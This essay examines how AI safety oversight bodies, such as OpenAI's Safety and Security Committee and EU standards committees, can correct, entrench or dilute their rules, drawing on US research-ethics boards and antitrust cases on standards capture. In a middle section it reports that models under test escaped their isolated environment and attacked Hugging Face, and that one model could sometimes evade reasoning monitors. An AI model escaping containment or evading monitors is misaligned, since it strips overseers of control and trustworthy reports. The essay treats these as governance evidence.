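# Keeping AI Safety Oversight Bodies Open to Correction of Their Own Rules

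## The oversight bodies and the rules they set

AI safety oversight bodies are the boards, committees, institutes and standards groups that set or apply safety rules for AI developers. Some sit inside the company whose work they judge (the overseen party), some belong to governments, and some consist of delegates from national standards organisations. Their rules specify which dangerous abilities a developer must test a new model for, what level of ability is too high, and what protections must be in place before release.

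Such rules rest on guesses about a technology that nobody understands well. Some are wrong from the start and others become wrong over time, so an oversight body needs a way to correct them. But the company being overseen usually wants changes too, and a procedure that makes it easy to fix a bad rule also makes it easy for the company to weaken a good one. If the body makes its rules hard to change to prevent this, it may also stop honest critics from getting them corrected. Research ethics boards, auditors and nuclear regulators have faced versions of this problem for decades. Most AI oversight bodies are only a few years old, and their powers differ greatly.

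### Committees inside AI companies

OpenAI has a staff group that gives advice, the Safety Advisory Group, and a board committee that can stop a release. The staff group works under OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), the company's rulebook for risks of severe harm, meaning thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. The group reads the test results for each new frontier model, judges whether the safeguards are sufficient, and makes a recommendation. OpenAI's leadership appoints its members and chair. The chief executive or a designee makes the final decision and may do so without the group. Under the framework, the group has no ability to "filibuster", so it cannot block a decision by itself.

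The board committee is the Safety and Security Committee (SSC). OpenAI (2024) announced it in May 2024 as an advisory panel that included the chief executive, Sam Altman, who left it later that year. It gained its current status in October 2025, when OpenAI turned its business into a public benefit corporation (a for-profit company with a stated public mission) controlled by a nonprofit now called the OpenAI Foundation. State attorneys general reviewed the change and obtained conditions. Under the California Attorney General's *Memorandum of Understanding* (2025), the SSC is a committee of the nonprofit's board and has an effective right of approval over the company's actions on safety and security. It can halt a release even if the company's own risk thresholds would permit it. The committee answers to the Foundation's board, which can also change its authority. The Attorney General must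 receive advance notice of any material change, but the memorandum does not grant a veto over it.

The committee has used its power, but outsiders were slow to learn of it. Its chair, the computer scientist Zico Kolter, told Fortune (2025) that the committee could request delays but declined to say whether it ever had. He later testified in the trial of *Musk v. Altman* that it had formally requested a delay twice and met no pushback, according to Not For Private Gain (2026), a coalition critical of the restructuring. The coalition also found no public evidence that the committee, whose members are part-time directors, has its own staff. If the committee depends on the company to tell it when a release should be halted, its power to halt releases is less effective.

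The public also cannot easily tell which body has acted. In late September 2026, OpenAI held back a model called GPT-6.1 Astra because it "didn't quite meet the bar", according to Saachi Jain, the company's head of safety systems. *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns* (Beaumont, 2026) attributed the decision to the company as a whole. Employees could provide some of the missing information, but they may be warier of trying after the dismissals that ABC News covered in October in *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026).

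On 9 September 2026 Paul Christiano joined the SSC. He led alignment research at OpenAI from 2017 to 2021, founded the nonprofit Alignment Research Center, and then evaluated frontier models for the US government. Axios' *OpenAI adds AI safety official to its board* says he joined the boards of both the company and the nonprofit. The OpenAI Foundation, which appointed him, says he has a seat on its own board but is only a non-voting observer on the company's. The difference matters because the Delaware Department of Justice's *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025) included a condition that within a year at least two Foundation directors, including the SSC's chair, would have no seat on the company's board. Until September only Kolter fitted that description. Christiano remains a government adviser but will now stand aside from all OpenAI matters and every model evaluation,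 so the government loses some of his expertise.

A dispute from the month before concerns the people who supply these committees with evidence. The Financial Times reported that OpenAI had disbanded its Preparedness team, which assessed catastrophic risks, at the end of July. Weeks earlier, OpenAI models under test had escaped their isolated environment and attacked Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models and data. TNW's *OpenAI split up the team that assessed catastrophic model risks* (2026) repeated the report and, on 18 August, added a denial from an OpenAI spokesperson: "We have not disbanded the Preparedness team". The Financial Times had not withdrawn its story. Both accounts agree that senior staff within existing teams now answer for areas such as biological and cyber risk, and OpenAI added that its research leaders in these areas report to Jain. The dispute is largely over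 whether this arrangement still amounts to a team. TNW worried that nobody below the top now has an overall view of the risks. It also made a fair case for the change, which is that a central risk office can end up filing warnings that nobody acts on, and analysts who sit beside the engineers may see more.

Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, has a Long-Term Benefit Trust (LTBT) whose trustees choose their own successors. The trustees hold a special class of shares that lets them elect and remove some of the company's directors, a share of the board designed to grow into a majority. They cannot stop a release, but they can influence the company through the directors they pick and by advising on changes to the Responsible Scaling Policy (RSP), Anthropic's voluntary framework for catastrophic risks. A large enough supermajority of stockholders can change the trust without the trustees'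 consent. Google DeepMind's oversight bodies are internal. Its Responsibility and Safety Council recommends whether a model should go ahead and on what terms, and an AGI Safety Council works with it on extreme risks from future systems. Management appoints both councils and can decline their advice.

### Government institutes and standards committees

Public bodies have more independence from any one developer, but most of them have no power over a release.

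| Body | Who appoints it | What it can block | Who can overrule it |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Office, the part of the European Commission that supervises general-purpose AI models | The Commission | Through the Commission, a model's presence on the EU market: the Commission can ask a provider to restrict, withdraw or recall it, and can fine one that refuses | The Court of Justice of the EU |
| US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), an office within the National Institute of Standards and Technology | The Department of Commerce | No release on its own authority; it tests models by agreement with developers | The Secretary of Commerce |
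| UK AI Security Institute, a research body within the science and technology department | The department | No release; it too relies on access that developers grant | Ministers |
| CEN-CENELEC JTC 21, the European committee drafting technical standards for the EU AI Act | National standards bodies, which send delegations | A draft standard, but no product | The Commission, which can refuse to recognise a standard or write its own specifications |
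| ISO/IEC JTC 1/SC 42, the international committee for AI standards | National standards bodies | A draft standard, but no product | Its parent organisations, on appeal; companies are also free to ignore a voluntary standard |

The Commission's enforcement powers over general-purpose models began only in August 2026, so there is little record of their use to judge them by. JTC 21 is stronger than it looks in the table, where the standards committees appear to be the weakest bodies. Once the Commission recognises a JTC 21 standard, a company that follows it is legally presumed to comply with the matching part of the AI Act. Companies can therefore cite the standard in their defence even where it contains an error.

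### Three layers of rule

A substantive rule defines what counts as safe or dangerous. The Preparedness Framework, for instance, sets a "Critical" level of cybersecurity capability. A model reaches this level if it can, without human help, find and exploit previously unknown flaws of every severity in many well-defended critical systems. It also reaches it if it can devise and carry out new kinds of attack on hardened targets given only a broad goal. A model at the lower "High" level needs strong safeguards before release, while a Critical model needs them during development.

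Procedural rules set who reviews what, and when. Before OpenAI releases any covered model, its staff run automated tests and report the results to the Safety Advisory Group. The group can decide whether the model has crossed a threshold or ask for a deeper study, such as laboratory work or an attempt by outside experts to draw out dangerous behaviour.

The amendment rule determines who may change all the other rules, and how. For the Preparedness Framework, the Safety Advisory Group reviews proposed changes and makes recommendations, and leadership decides, just as it does for a release. In May 2026, OpenAI set out a fuller procedure for its *Frontier Governance Framework*, a shorter document it wrote to satisfy Californian and European law. Seven parties may propose an update, including the Safety Advisory Group, the general counsel and the Head of Preparedness. The legal department runs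 the process, and the company publishes its reasons for any material change within 30 days. Material updates go to the SSC "for oversight", a weaker term than approval. The committee's general right to approve safety actions may well extend to these updates, but *Not For Private Gain* points out that OpenAI has not publicly explained how far that right reaches. If the reorganisation at issue in the Preparedness dispute left the post of Head of Preparedness empty, it also removed one of the seven parties that can propose an update.

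A bad threshold does harm until someone changes it, and a bad amendment rule can prevent the correction of that and every other mistake in the rules. A body can get around the amendment rule by departing from a text without rewriting it, as the SSC does whenever it stops a model that the thresholds would allow. This fixes the single case but leaves the faulty threshold in place for the next committee to find.

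### Entrenchment, dilution and capture

Entrenchment means that a body's rules or members stay in place after the reasons for them have gone. Dilution means weakening a sound safety rule to suit the overseen party. Applying either term to a rule requires judging whether the rule was still justified, which is usually what people dispute when they argue over changing it.

OpenAI's April 2025 revision of its Preparedness Framework shows how hard it can be to tell whether a rule change is a correction or a dilution. Fortune (2025) reported that the company had previously said it would release no model above "medium" risk, but would now consider releasing even a model with critical risk if a rival had already released a similar one. Safety experts disagreed about the changes. The text is somewhat stricter than that summary suggests. OpenAI may lower its safeguards in response to a rival only if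 doing so does not meaningfully raise overall risk, if it announces the adjustment, and if it stays more protective than the rival. OpenAI said it dropped the "low" and "medium" levels because they played no part in the actual work. Whether readers see the revision as dilution or correction will depend on whether they think the old limit was sound or would only have handed the market to less careful developers. The clause on rivals is still the more worrying part, because the company that wants to release the model also judges whether the conditions are met.

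An oversight body is captured when the interests it is meant to oversee control its decisions. A captured body will often weaken its rules, but it may also keep outdated ones in place. A large developer that has already paid to meet an outdated requirement can have good reason to want it kept, since newcomers would have to pay as well. Capture is hard to prove from outside, so critics mostly have to point to conflicts of interest. Not For Private Gain notes, for example, that two directors who recently joined both OpenAI boards run companies that are significant OpenAI customers. These ties justify scrutiny of the directors' votes but don't show how they have voted.

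A remedy for entrenchment can cause dilution, and vice versa. Suppose a committee finds that its cyber test no longer separates dangerous models from harmless ones, but replacing a test takes a unanimous vote and six months' notice. These requirements stop the company from swapping tests at will, as the committee's founders intended, but they also keep a useless test in force for half a year, perhaps through two or three releases. So the committee lets the head of testing replace a test overnight. A year later, a model fails a good test in the week before launch, the head of testing declares the test out of date, and the model passes the new one. The paperwork for this dishonest replacement would look much like the paperwork for the honest one.

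A partial solution is to let a body be stricter than its rules but never laxer, which is how the SSC's power to halt releases works. This helps against dilution, but it doesn't fix a rule that is too strict or one that focuses everyone on the wrong danger.

### Rules that age within months

AI thresholds and tests go out of date faster than most regulators' rules. OpenAI first treated a released model as High in cybersecurity in February 2026. On 7 August, the company announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it could not rule out the Critical level for a coming model, Astra. It confirmed that level on 1 September in *Path to Astra* (2026) and released the model two days later.

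The April 2025 framework still applied. In it, OpenAI said it expected to update the document before any model became Critical. It had not yet specified what safeguards such a model would need, and the framework required it to halt further development until it did. OpenAI had published no update by September 2026. It paused some training for two weeks, held its largest training run until 28 August, continued smaller-scale work under tighter controls, and devised new safeguards, which it then judged sufficient. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) conceded in mid-August that the company needed an approach that went beyond the current framework. Not For Private Gain call the new measures improvised. The delays were a real sacrifice and count in OpenAI's favour, but the company worked out the standard and measured the model against it within the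 same few weeks, under pressure to release.

Tests can become outdated faster than thresholds. Astra scored 100% on ExploitBench, a benchmark of whether a model can turn known software flaws into working attacks. A perfect score cannot distinguish a very capable model from a still more capable one, and OpenAI also worried that Astra's training data might have included the answers. OpenAI then built a replacement from 20 serious, more recently disclosed flaws in V8, the software that runs JavaScript in Chrome. The replacement will probably become outdated quickly too, since later models may be trained on text that describes those flaws.

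Procedures also become outdated. Before the Hugging Face incident, OpenAI used automated monitors to check models' written reasoning for signs of misconduct, mainly on the work it thought riskiest. The monitors did not cover the evaluations in which the incident began. In August, the company extended monitoring to all training and evaluation involving tools for its stronger models, but monitoring was becoming less effective. In September, OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) reported that Astra was harder to monitor than its predecessor and could sometimes evade the internal monitors when testers asked it to.

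The framework uses some fixed baselines, which slow the rate at which its rules go out of date. It measures biological risk against the tools available in 2021, and AI self-improvement against what OpenAI's researchers could do in 2024. A fixed baseline helps keep the rules from being weakened, because nobody can redefine danger as whatever goes slightly beyond last year's product. It also gets harder to apply each year, as fewer people can say with confidence what a novice could have managed in 2021.

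The oversight bodies' schedules were not designed for the speed at which AI is advancing. OpenAI's first model rated Critical in cybersecurity came seven months after its first rated High. The company's Preparedness Framework provides for a review at least once a year, and an ISO standard typically takes about three years to write.

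## How oversight bodies become entrenched

Outdated rules survive for reasons besides slow review schedules. A body's staff may come to rely on a rule because following it keeps them out of trouble, or a company that profits from the rule may gain control over the people who could change it. US research ethics boards have the best-documented history of a body protecting itself, and two US Supreme Court cases show in unusual detail how companies used standards bodies against their competitors.

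### From volunteer committees to compliance offices

An institutional review board (IRB) is a US committee that must approve research on human subjects before it starts. IRBs exist because researchers abused their subjects. The AAUP, an association of American professors, recounts that in 1963 researchers injected live cancer cells into poor elderly hospital patients without their consent. The hospital's research committee never reviewed the work, and three doctors had objected to it. *Regulating Human Research*, by the sociologist Sarah Babb, describes the Tuskegee study of African American men with syphilis. Researchers told the men they had "bad blood", watched them for decades and never offered them penicillin. Public outrage led Congress to pass the National Research Act in 1974, and the regulations that followed made IRB review a condition of federally funded research.

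For the next quarter of a century the boards were fairly amateurish. Babb, who interviewed more than fifty people in and around the system, found that an unpaid professor usually ran each board with one clerical assistant. Members took the ethics seriously but often paid little attention to the exact wording of the regulations. Their federal supervisor, the Office for Protection from Research Risks (OPRR), mostly relied on written promises from universities. According to the HHS Office of Inspector General, which audits the US health department, OPRR made only one investigative site visit between April 1997 and May 1998.

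In June 1998, the HHS Office of Inspector General warned in *Institutional Review Boards* that large caseloads and conflicts of interest were straining the boards. OPRR became much tougher. The Inspector General's *Protecting Subjects* counted ten on-site investigations between June 1998 and March 2000, and suspensions of federally funded research at seven institutions. IFP, a think tank that wants faster scientific research, counts eight major hospitals and universities where HHS suspended or restricted research between 1998 and 2002.

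The crackdown came in two waves, according to the blog post *Astralcodexten IRB history error*, though popular accounts sometimes blame all of it on one death at Johns Hopkins University. The first wave followed the auditors' report. The second came three years later, when Ellen Roche, a healthy volunteer in an asthma study at Johns Hopkins, died in June 2001 and research there was suspended the next month.

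The suspension at Duke University Medical Center in May 1999 lasted four days. The Duke Chronicle's *Government halts Duke's human research* (1999) listed the complaints of the regulator, OPRR. Duke's director and assistant director of grants and contracts sat on the IRB, so officials with a stake in winning research money were helping to judge the research. The board had failed to carry out "substantive and meaningful continuing review" of projects, and Duke had more research than one board could handle. OPRR had already found two corrective plans unsatisfactory. These were real faults, and they count against the common claim that the crackdown was only about paperwork. IFP claims, more carefully, that inspections focused "in large part" on small procedural lapses.

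Universities responded mainly by improving their paperwork, which Babb attributes to what regulators could check. Federal auditors have no power to set ethical precedents, so they can't easily tell a board that it misjudged a risk. They can check whether a properly constituted committee made the decision, considered every criterion in the regulations, and kept records to prove it. Universities feared for their funding and weren't sure what would count as compliance, so they adopted the most conservative reading of the rules, a response Babb calls "hypercompliance", and hired professionals to apply it.

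By 2007, more than half of the IRB offices in one survey had at least three full-time staff, and the median cost of running an IRB at an academic medical centre was $781,224 a year. The staff took over many decisions. They judged which studies were exempt from review and told researchers how to rewrite applications before the committee saw them. Professors still discussed the hardest ethical cases, but most applications never reached a meeting.

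The threat that created these offices later weakened. *OHRP Compliance Oversight Letters*, a review of findings by OPRR's successor, the Office for Human Research Protections (OHRP), counts 269 letters to 155 institutions between October 1998 and June 2002, or about six a month. Over the next five years there were 235 letters to 146 institutions, or about four a month. When Babb visited OHRP, it had 22 employees to oversee more than ten thousand boards, and it usually audited a board only after hearing of a problem. The compliance offices remained, but they still had regulations to administer, so their survival alone doesn't prove entrenchment. Even so, a university had little reason to test whether it could safely do less, since one bad audit could cost far more than the compliance staff's salaries.

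### Why caution rarely gets a board into trouble

If an IRB approves a study and a volunteer dies, investigators arrive, newspapers report the death, and the government may halt every other study at the university. If the board delays a good study for a year, the researchers complain, but the patients whom the treatment would have helped never learn of the delay. IFP reports an estimate that delays to ISIS-2, a trial of heart attack treatments published in 1988, led to several thousand deaths. The exact number is uncertain because it depends on how quickly doctors would have acted on earlier results. But even a tenth of that figure would be hundreds of deaths, and nobody would have punished an IRB for them.

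The same incentive affects the board's rules. An extra form creates little work for the board because researchers fill it in. Removing the form saves the board little work and exposes it to blame if something goes wrong afterwards. The board will therefore add a rule after each scandal and will rarely have an incentive to remove one. *Regulating Creativity*, a law review article on IRBs, describes researchers who fear that their whole university could lose its federal funding and respond with either "resentful compliance" or "fearful avoidance". That fear also makes them less likely to tell the board which of its rules are useless.

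Morris, Jussim and colleagues (2025), in *Science Is the Thing*, give an example from Indiana University in 2006. Morris had designed a brain-imaging study and wanted to be one of its subjects so that his students could watch. The IRB asked, "How will the investigator consent himself?" Approval arrived after the semester had ended. Consent is meant to ensure that subjects understand the risks, and Morris already understood them better than anyone, so the board was asking for a procedure whose purpose had been met. Morris and his colleagues are critics with grievances of their own, and their examples can't show how often such things happen.

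The sociologist Robert Merton described this process in "Bureaucratic Structure and Personality" (1940). An organisation needs its officials to behave predictably, so it trains and rewards them for keeping to the rules. Over time they come to value the rules for their own sake and apply them even where doing so defeats their purpose, which sociologists call goal displacement. Merton's example was Bernt Balchen, the Norwegian pilot who flew Richard Byrd over the South Pole. US officials ruled in 1931 that Balchen could not yet become a citizen, because his time in Antarctica with an American expedition had interrupted his five years of residence. Merton's officials could be entirely sincere, and replacing them with more public-spirited people would not change what the organisation rewards.

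### How strong the case against IRBs is

*Burdens on Research Imposed by Institutional Review Boards* (Silberman and Kahn, 2011) gathered evidence from 52 studies. IRBs that received identical protocols (the written plans for a study) sometimes demanded different and even competing revisions, and some of their decisions conflicted with federal guidance. Researchers can compare boards by sending them the same protocols. Jerry Goldman and Martin Katz did this in 1982, submitting three protocols to 32 boards, of which 22 took part, according to the National Academies' *Selected Studies of IRB Operations*.

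Inconsistency isn't by itself a sign of entrenchment, because thoughtful people can disagree about a risk. But consistency is one of the main purposes of detailed procedure. Silberman and Kahn thought their evidence was enough to show that IRBs imposed some burden that protected no one, but too thin to estimate how much or, except for research at multiple sites, to guide reform.

Observing actual meetings gives better evidence of goal displacement. Charles Lidz and colleagues documented 104 reviews by 20 panels at 10 large medical institutions. *Reimagining Human Research Protections for 21st Century Science* reports that the panels asked for changes to the consent document in 88% of cases, but half of the reviews did not compare the study's risks with its benefits. For studies with more than minimal risk, 21% of reviews did not address how to reduce that risk. Some members may have settled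 these points on their own before the meeting. Even so, the panels spent their meeting time on the document an auditor would be most likely to read.

Boards also extended their reach. University of Illinois scholars called this "mission creep" in a report summarised in the University of Illinois News Bureau's *Boards that oversee human-subject research need overhaul*. Universities had applied rules designed for medical experiments to surveys and interviews, including work with no federal funding. One board investigated an English professor for writing an autobiographical essay without its approval. C. K. Gunsalus, the report's main author, said boards spent too much time on "form over substance". Gunsalus also thought the red tape was leading researchers to despise ethical review, which would make the boards worse at their original job.

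The spread into social research required no amendment to the federal regulations. Babb attributes it to new local interpretations of old rules, and Morris and colleagues note that by 2006 at least 174 institutions had chosen not to apply the federal rules to research without federal funding. The others could have done the same. An amendment rule therefore gives only partial protection against a body that wants more to do, because the body can expand its work by reinterpreting the existing text.

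Babb's history also contains some evidence of self-correction. IRB administrators later campaigned for more flexible treatment of social research, and researchers in sociology and anthropology got some relief. When reviews became slow enough to obstruct medical research, universities pressed their IRB offices to work faster, and the offices simplified their procedures. The professional staff therefore sometimes helped to loosen the rules, when someone with influence could show them the problems the rules caused.

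Reformers have found it harder to remove duplicate reviews. Since 2018 the National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main US funder of medical research, has required a single IRB for studies at several sites. IFP reports that in one vaccine trial, sites that handed review to a central board got approval in 81 days on average, compared with 121 days elsewhere. But some of them kept doing parts of their own local review after agreeing to give it up. *Responses to Commentaries on "Ethics as if Your Life Depended on It"*, published in 2026, cites later research which concluded that the reform had often "shifted or even increased burden". Local offices apparently didn't trust another board to protect them, even when it could under the rules.

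### When IRBs were too weak

IRBs have become too strict, but some of their worst failures came from doing too little, which complicates the remedy. Jesse Gelsinger died in September 1999 after receiving experimental gene therapy at the University of Pennsylvania. *Medical Research Oversight From the Corporate Governance Perspective* (Saver, 2004) lists what investigators found. Gelsinger did not meet the study's narrow criteria for taking part. The consent form that the IRB approved left out earlier patients' complications and the deaths of animals given the therapy. The lead researcher owned 30% of the company sponsoring the trial, and the university owned 3.2%. The researchers had also failed to tell the IRB about severe side effects in earlier subjects, so the board's failure was partly due to missing information.

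Roche's death at Johns Hopkins raised similar problems. The board had approved a standard consent form that didn't mention the drug's danger to the lungs, and it did not discuss each protocol in detail with most members present. At the M.D. Anderson Cancer Center in Texas, researchers tested a cancer drug on about 195 people without telling them that the centre's president held a large stake in the company developing it. The president later made about $6 million by selling a fifth of those shares. Saver reports that critics thought IRBs favoured researchers and institutions over the people in the studies, which is almost the opposite of the Illinois complaint.

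Public Citizen, a consumer advocacy group, likewise argues that federal enforcement has become too weak, and called it "moribund" after an official review in 2017. In a survey that the National Academies summarise, between 96% and 99% of each group questioned, including board members and researchers, agreed that the boards' reviews had protected subjects at least to some extent. The question set a low bar and measured opinion, but the answers suggest that most researchers wanted to improve the boards rather than abolish them.

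Both sets of criticisms can be true. A board that mainly protects its institution has reason to be strict with a harmless interview study, where strictness does the institution little harm, and gentle with a famous doctor whose trial brings in money. A more useful test of a board is therefore whether its strictness matches the size of the risk, since counting how often it says no won't show whether it is doing its job. Few people have tried to test this. Silberman and Kahn noted in 2011 that no national system gathered such evidence, and a University of Pennsylvania resource page lists a 2023 report in which the US Government Accountability Office was still calling for federal action to examine how well IRBs work.

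### How companies have taken control of standards bodies

OPRR, which regulated the IRBs, also had a conflict of interest, because it was part of NIH, which funded much of the research that OPRR policed. In Relias Media's *Shalala takes clinical trials oversight away from NIH, but doubts remain*, OPRR staff said that other parts of NIH had sometimes altered OPRR's policy recommendations before the department's leadership saw them. The government moved the office out of NIH in 2000. Standards bodies are more exposed to such influence because they depend on volunteers, many of whom draw their salaries from companies.

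*American Society of Mechanical Engineers v. Hydrolevel* (1982) concerned a boiler safety code that required a device to cut off the fuel when the water level falls too low. McDonnell & Miller dominated the market for these devices. Hydrolevel, a small competitor, sold a version with a time delay, and in 1971 it won over an important customer.

A vice-president of McDonnell & Miller was also vice-chairman of the engineers' subcommittee responsible for that part of the code. He and colleagues met the subcommittee's chairman, who worked for an insurance company, and they planned a letter to the society asking whether a cut-off with a time delay would satisfy the code. The society's staff passed the letter to the chairman, who drafted a reply that cast doubt on such devices, and a staff member signed it on the society's letterhead. McDonnell & Miller's salespeople then used the reply to persuade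 customers that Hydrolevel's product was unsafe. The society later issued a correction, but Hydrolevel never recovered and sold its assets for scrap value.

The Supreme Court held, six to three, that the society was liable under antitrust law for what its officials did with its apparent authority, even though the society gained nothing. The majority thought liability would encourage standards bodies to supervise their volunteers. Two well-placed people had needed to control only one interpretation of the rule on fuel cut-offs, which was sound and was never amended.

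In *Allied Tube & Conduit v. Indian Head* (1988), companies won a vote on the rule itself. The National Fire Protection Association publishes a model electrical code that many US states and cities turn into law. A maker of plastic conduit, the tubing that protects electrical wires, proposed that the code allow its product. An expert panel agreed, so the proposal needed only a majority vote at the association's 1980 annual meeting.

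Allied Tube, the largest US producer of steel conduit, and other steel companies recruited 230 people to join the association and vote against the proposal. Allied's own 155 recruits included employees from divisions that sold no electrical products and a sales director's wife. The companies spent more than $100,000 on the operation. At the meeting, group leaders used walkie-talkies and hand signals to tell the recruits how to vote. The proposal lost by 394 votes to 390.

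The steel companies had a safety argument, since burning plastic can give off toxic fumes. They had also followed the association's rules, so its board let the result stand. But the Supreme Court ruled that antitrust law still applied. Allied had claimed the freedom that companies generally have to lobby a government for a law that hurts their competitors. The Court rejected this claim because the association was a private body in which people with a financial interest made the decision. A body can therefore follow its amendment rule exactly and still produce a captured decision if the rule lets anyone who pays a membership fee vote.

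The membership of JTC 21, the European AI standards committee, has attracted suspicion for this reason. Corporate Europe Observatory, which campaigns against corporate lobbying, examined it in *Bias baked in* (2025). Of the 143 members the organisation identified, 54 came from companies and 24 from consultancies, together making up 55%. Civil society accounted for 9%.

The usual reply to such figures is that national standards bodies, not companies, cast the formal votes, so nobody could defeat a European AI standard by packing a meeting with sales staff. The votes also follow a process that aims at consensus, and EU law tells the European standards organisations to help consumer groups, trade unions and small businesses take part. The reply is weaker on drafting. Experts spend years choosing the wording before any national body votes, and a large company can pay someone to attend every meeting,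 while a charity often can't. However, companies' interests also conflict with one another, and companies have much of the knowledge about how to build and test AI systems.

### Explaining and proving capture

Marver Bernstein's *Regulating Business by Independent Commission* (1955) argues that most regulators drift towards the industry as they age. In his account, a public campaign creates a zealous agency, but the public then loses interest and leaves it to face a well-organised industry almost alone. The agency becomes cautious, relies on precedent, and eventually does little more than protect the existing arrangements. OPRR doesn't fit this pattern very well, since it was quiet for years and became aggressive only after auditors embarrassed it. The same drift is still a risk for bodies that AI companies set up after a scare, because outsiders may lose interest long before a body loses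 its formal powers.

George Stigler doubted that regulators usually start out zealous. His "The Theory of Economic Regulation" (1971) argued that industries generally obtain regulation for their own benefit. A few companies each gain a great deal from a favourable rule, so they will pay to get it, while the cost to each member of the public is too small to be worth a fight. The theory fits the steel companies' $100,000, because they stood to lose much more if builders switched to plastic. It fits IRBs less well, because many of the researchers they oversee dislike the rules.

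Capture theory is easy to overuse, because almost any regulation helps some company. In *Preventing Regulatory Capture* (2014), Daniel Carpenter and David Moss ask anyone alleging capture to first state what the public interest required, specifically enough for others to dispute, and then show that policy moved away from it and towards the industry's interest. They must also show that the industry intended the change and acted in a way that could plausibly have caused it.

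*Allied Tube* comes close to meeting this standard. An expert panel had approved the proposal before it was voted down, and the steel companies' planning was evidence of both intent and action. The published figures on JTC 21 meet none of the three requirements. This doesn't clear the committee, since evidence of intent may emerge only in a lawsuit, as it did for the boiler code. Accusations against individuals call for a high standard of proof, but someone designing a new body can reasonably guard against capture with much less evidence.

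### Whether rules become harder to change with age

These theories suggest that a rule should become harder to revise the longer it lasts. James March, Martin Schulz and Xueguang Zhou studied this question in *The Dynamics of Rules* (2000), using about a century of written rules at Stanford University. They used each rule's history of revisions to analyse how the chance of revision varies with age. People get used to an old rule and build other practices around it, which makes revision less likely, even as the need for revision grows because the world has moved away from what its writers expected.

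Statistics of this kind are easy to misread, because a body's revision rate can fall even when it remains just as willing to fix faulty rules. Suppose that a body has 100 rules, half of them faulty. Each year, among the rules it has not yet revised, it revises half of the faulty ones and a tenth of the sound ones. In the first year it revises 30% of its rules, which leaves 25 faulty rules and 45 sound ones in their original form. In the second year it revises about 17 of these 70, or 24%, and in the third year about 19% of the remainder. The rate falls every year because the body has already revised many of the faulty rules, so the remaining original rules are better on average.

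A falling revision rate in an AI company's safety framework would be weak evidence of entrenchment. The evidence would be stronger if the company also recorded which rules its staff thought were faulty, because an observer could then track only those rules and see whether they were getting harder to change.

### Signs to look for in an AI safety body

The changes reviewers ask for are the easiest sign of self-protection to measure. An outsider with access to a committee's comments could repeat Lidz's exercise and count how many led to a different test, threshold or safeguard, and how many only changed the wording of a document. *Dial E for Ethical Enforcement* (Sahoo, Jain and colleagues, 2026) argues that in AI governance a record of "due consideration" can take the place of a changed decision. The paper offers an argument and a simple model but no data from real committees, so this count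 would be a useful test of its claim. A high share of wording changes would not prove that a committee is protecting itself, because correcting a misleading safety report can also prevent harm.

A body that protects itself will also tend to keep careful records of approvals that went wrong but no records of the losses caused by delay. It may keep requiring a test that no longer distinguishes between models, because someone would have to take responsibility for dropping it. It may start reviewing low-risk products even though its written remit hasn't changed. It is useful to ask its staff what evidence would persuade them to remove a particular requirement. If they can only answer that the requirement is in the framework, goal displacement has probably begun, and hostility to the person asking is another warning sign.

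Signs of capture are often found in lists of names and dates. A sudden rise in membership before a vote is suspicious, especially if one company is paying the fees. So is an official interpretation that one or two officers wrote without showing the full committee, or a request for an interpretation that does not disclose which company wants the answer. When a company appoints the members of its own oversight committee, it would help to compare what the technical staff recommended with what reached the board. OPRR's staff knew that others were changing their advice, but nobody could have learned this from reading the final policies.

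Complaints can help show whether a body is protecting itself or some of its members have taken control. In the first case, nearly everyone it oversees tends to complain, as researchers of all kinds did about IRBs. In the second, the established companies are often content and the complaints come from newcomers, such as the makers of plastic conduit and the new boiler device. If large AI developers praised a testing requirement that smaller ones called pointless, it might still be sound, because large developers usually build the more dangerous models, but someone with no stake in either group should check it.

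## How critics come to be treated as opponents

To learn of faults in its rules, an oversight body needs people who are willing to complain. Those who know a rule best usually work for the company or agency that its faults would embarrass, so they can easily lose their standing or their job by complaining.

Suppose a tester at an AI company tells the safety committee that one of its cyber tests no longer measures anything. The people who wrote the test feel accused of carelessness and start to wonder why she is raising this now. Perhaps she lost an argument last month, or wants the committee to adopt a test of her own. Speculating about her motives is easier than checking the test, which would take weeks. When nobody answers her, she shows her results to an expert at another organisation. The committee now has to decide whether she had permission to share them. It is much better equipped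 to do this than to check the test, because it has a confidentiality policy, a security team and a range of penalties. The inquiry will go through her messages in detail without establishing whether she was right about the test.

Everyone involved can be sincere, and the tester may have broken the policy. But the committee is now judging her loyalty instead of her complaint about the rule, and it can reach a decision without finding out whether she was right.

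### Why groups judge the critic first

Matthew Hornsey, a social psychologist, has run many experiments on how people react to criticism of their own group. In a typical design, which he and Imani used in 2004, Australian students read an interview excerpt that criticised Australians. The criticism was the same, but some students believed the speaker was Australian and others believed the speaker was foreign. They judged the foreigner and the foreigner's remarks more harshly, and telling them that the foreigner had lived in Australia for years didn't help. The critic's perceived motives mattered more, since students tended to assume that a fellow Australian meant the criticism constructively. In a companion paper, Hornsey, Trembath and Gunthorpe found that Australian critics who seemed to care little about the country lost this advantage.

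Esposo, Hornsey and Spoor (2013) varied the quality of critics' arguments and found that better arguments helped insiders but not outsiders. Hornsey and colleagues (2005) found that insiders lost much of their advantage when they took their criticism to an outside audience. If colleagues react the same way, a safety researcher whose job is to talk to other organisations is in an awkward position, because that work can make an insider look like an outsider.

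These experiments are better evidence of the direction of the bias than of its size in a real institution. The participants used questionnaires to rate strangers' remarks. They had not written the rule being criticized and couldn't dismiss the critic. A committee might be more open than the students, since hearing objections is part of its job, or less open, since the objections concern its own work.

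A committee under pressure may also take in less information from any source. Barry Staw, Lance Sandelands and Jane Dutton (1981) proposed that threatened organisations become rigid: they rely on fewer sources of information and on what they already believe, and they move decisions to the top. They based this theory on earlier research on individuals, groups and organisations, and left it for others to test. They thought the reaction could help against a familiar threat, because a well-practised response is then often correct, but that it does most damage when the threat is new. After an embarrassing incident, an AI safety body needs to hear about unfamiliar faults, but this is when its leaders are most likely to restrict who may talk to whom.

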